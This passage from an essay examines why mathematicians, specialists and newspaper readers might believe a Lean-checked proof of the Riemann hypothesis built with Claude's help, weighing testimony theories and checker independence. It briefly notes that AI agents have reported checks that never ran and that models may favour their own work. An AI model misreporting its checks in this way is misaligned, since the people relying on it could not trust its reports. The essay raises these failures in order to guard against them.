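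Claude helped find the proof, and Claude Code helped Sutherland check it. Claude also built much of the checker con-leche. De Moura writes that Claude implemented it and proved it consistent, under Breitner's heavy supervision.

Breitner writes that on 30 July he asked Claude for a modified version of nanoda that would justify each step it took in a simple system of set theory. After a few weeks this program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use and he abandoned it. One of its components became a separate tool, and he regards the attempt as a crucial step towards con-leche. So Breitner set the goals and decided which approaches to drop, while Claude did much of the building.

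If the evidence for the theorem were a set of favourable reviews by Claude, Claude's part in the proof would be a serious defeater. Language models tend to miss the same errors when they check a proof repeatedly, and some favour their own work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. The announcement came the day after its stock market debut, and Alpöge acknowledged that people might be cynical about the timing.

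However, nobody has to take Claude's word for these contributions. If Claude had made a mistake in the proof, the kernels should have rejected it. If con-leche's checking code had contained a mistake, the official kernel should have rejected the proof of con-leche's correctness. If Claude Code had invented a result in Sutherland's table, someone else's run would have shown a different one.

Setting aside everything Claude touched except the proof itself removes con-leche, con-ron and Sutherland's table. It leaves the official kernel, nanoda, Mathlib's definition and the dozens of people who compiled the library. The case for the proof is still strong, but it depends more on how independent the remaining checkers are, and the Collatz disproof got past both the official kernel and an out-of-date nanoda. According to Maier, some of Alpöge's code uses tactics that skip Lean's usual preliminary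 checks. Those checks would have stopped the Collatz disproof, so this code relies more on the kernels to catch errors than ordinary code does.

Some invented numbers show how much independence matters. Suppose a reader gives an announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis a one in a thousand chance of being sound, since almost all earlier ones were wrong. Three checkers each pass nearly all sound proofs and 1% of faulty ones. If their mistakes are independent, only one faulty proof in a million passes all three, so a proof that passes has a 99.9% chance of being sound. But if the second checker passes half of the faulty proofs that the first one missed, and the third passes half of those that remain, one faulty proof in 400 passes all three, and the chance that a passing proof is sound falls to about 29%. Real kernels probably pass far fewer than 1% of faulty proofs, but adding closely related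 checkers would still achieve little.

Anyone can repeat the checks, which is the best answer to the worry about Claude. Sutherland posted the export, its hash and the necessary commands. Con-leche takes about two minutes to build and under four minutes to run on a machine with 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. That is more than most laptops have, but universities and companies have plenty of such machines.

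Anyone who reruns the checks no longer needs to trust Sutherland, Claude Code or the communities about the result. If the exported file contains a valid proof of Mathlib's statement, the Riemann hypothesis is true, no matter where the file came from.

Someone who reruns a check still has to trust the checker, though. Anyone who reran the false Collatz disproof with the same versions of Lean and nanoda would have got the same wrong result.

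### Three believers

Sutherland is in the best position of the three. Fricker would require him to have evidence that Claude Code ran the checkers and that they are reliable about this proof. He can get the first from the logs. For the second, he has the agreement of checkers written by different people, the correctness proof of con-leche, and an explanation of why a kernel that follows its rules can't pass an invalid step. This should satisfy Fricker. A strict reductionist might object that Sutherland knows much of this from other people, unless he has studied the kernels himself.

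An anti-reductionist would not require Sutherland to assemble this evidence first. But agents are known to have reported checks that never ran, and this record is a defeater for Claude Code's unsupported report. So on this view too, Sutherland should open the logs. Once they remove the doubt, he may believe the result without a theory of why checkers are reliable. Maier reports that he told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero".

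A number theorist who ran none of the checks herself might have had only Alpöge's note on 20 November, in which he wrote that he believed he had a proof. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, had seen no more than that when he called the result the biggest thing ever to happen in mathematics, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026). The long record of failed proofs is a defeater for any author's word on this problem, even a serious number theorist's. Both sides should therefore have told her to wait for the checks, which took only hours.

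After the certification, she could read Mathlib's definition herself and rely on others only for the proof. Fricker would want her to have reasons for believing the communities, and she could find some. That summer, Lean's developers had published detailed accounts of bugs in their own kernel, and any outsider with a large computer could have exposed a false certification. Hume would point out that the communities have an interest in Lean's reputation, but certifying a false proof of such a famous theorem would have badly damaged that reputation. These reasons come largely from testimony, so they would not satisfy a strict reductionist. For an anti-reductionist, the certification is enough, because it removes the one doubt that stood in the way of accepting the proof.

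She could accept the theorem and still deny that mathematicians have a proof of it. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people must be able to share a proof and gain insight from it. By that definition, 17 million lines that nobody understands are not a proof. This is consistent with Duede and Davey's earlier view that a transparent checker can let us know that a theorem is true. The communities certified that the Lean proof is valid, and they too looked forward to work that would explain its ideas.

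A newspaper reader had much less to go on. The Straits Times reported at 20:00 UTC on 20 November that nobody had independently verified the claim. According to the times in Sutherland's table, nanoda had accepted the export 54 minutes earlier. A reader who withheld belief that evening was still reasonable, because a check can't support the belief of someone who doesn't know it took place.

In the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich gives a better reason for confidence. He did not yet understand the proof, but said that the computer is "way pickier than I am". The reporter also paraphrases him as saying that Claude followed the code and said the proof was true. Kontorovich's quoted words are about "the computer", and Lean is the program that checks Lean code, so the reporter seems to have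 confused Claude with Lean. Anyone who took the paraphrase literally would think the evidence was a review by the same model that had helped find the proof, which would be a good reason for doubt.

Burge's Acceptance Principle entitles a reader to believe, by default, what a source presents as true. On the first evening, both reports said only that Alpöge had announced a proof, so the principle entitled this reader to believe that the announcement had been made, but not that the proof was correct.

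On an anti-reductionist view, a reader who saw the certification reported in newspapers was entitled to believe the theorem unless she had a particular reason to doubt it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's continued listing of the problem as unsolved was not such a reason, because the institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny whatever the checkers report.

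A reductionist would want a layperson who believes the certifiers to have some idea why they deserve belief. She doesn't need to know what a kernel is for that. It might be enough to know that the files are public, that many people with no stake in Anthropic have checked them, and that a rejection by any of the checkers would have been front-page news.
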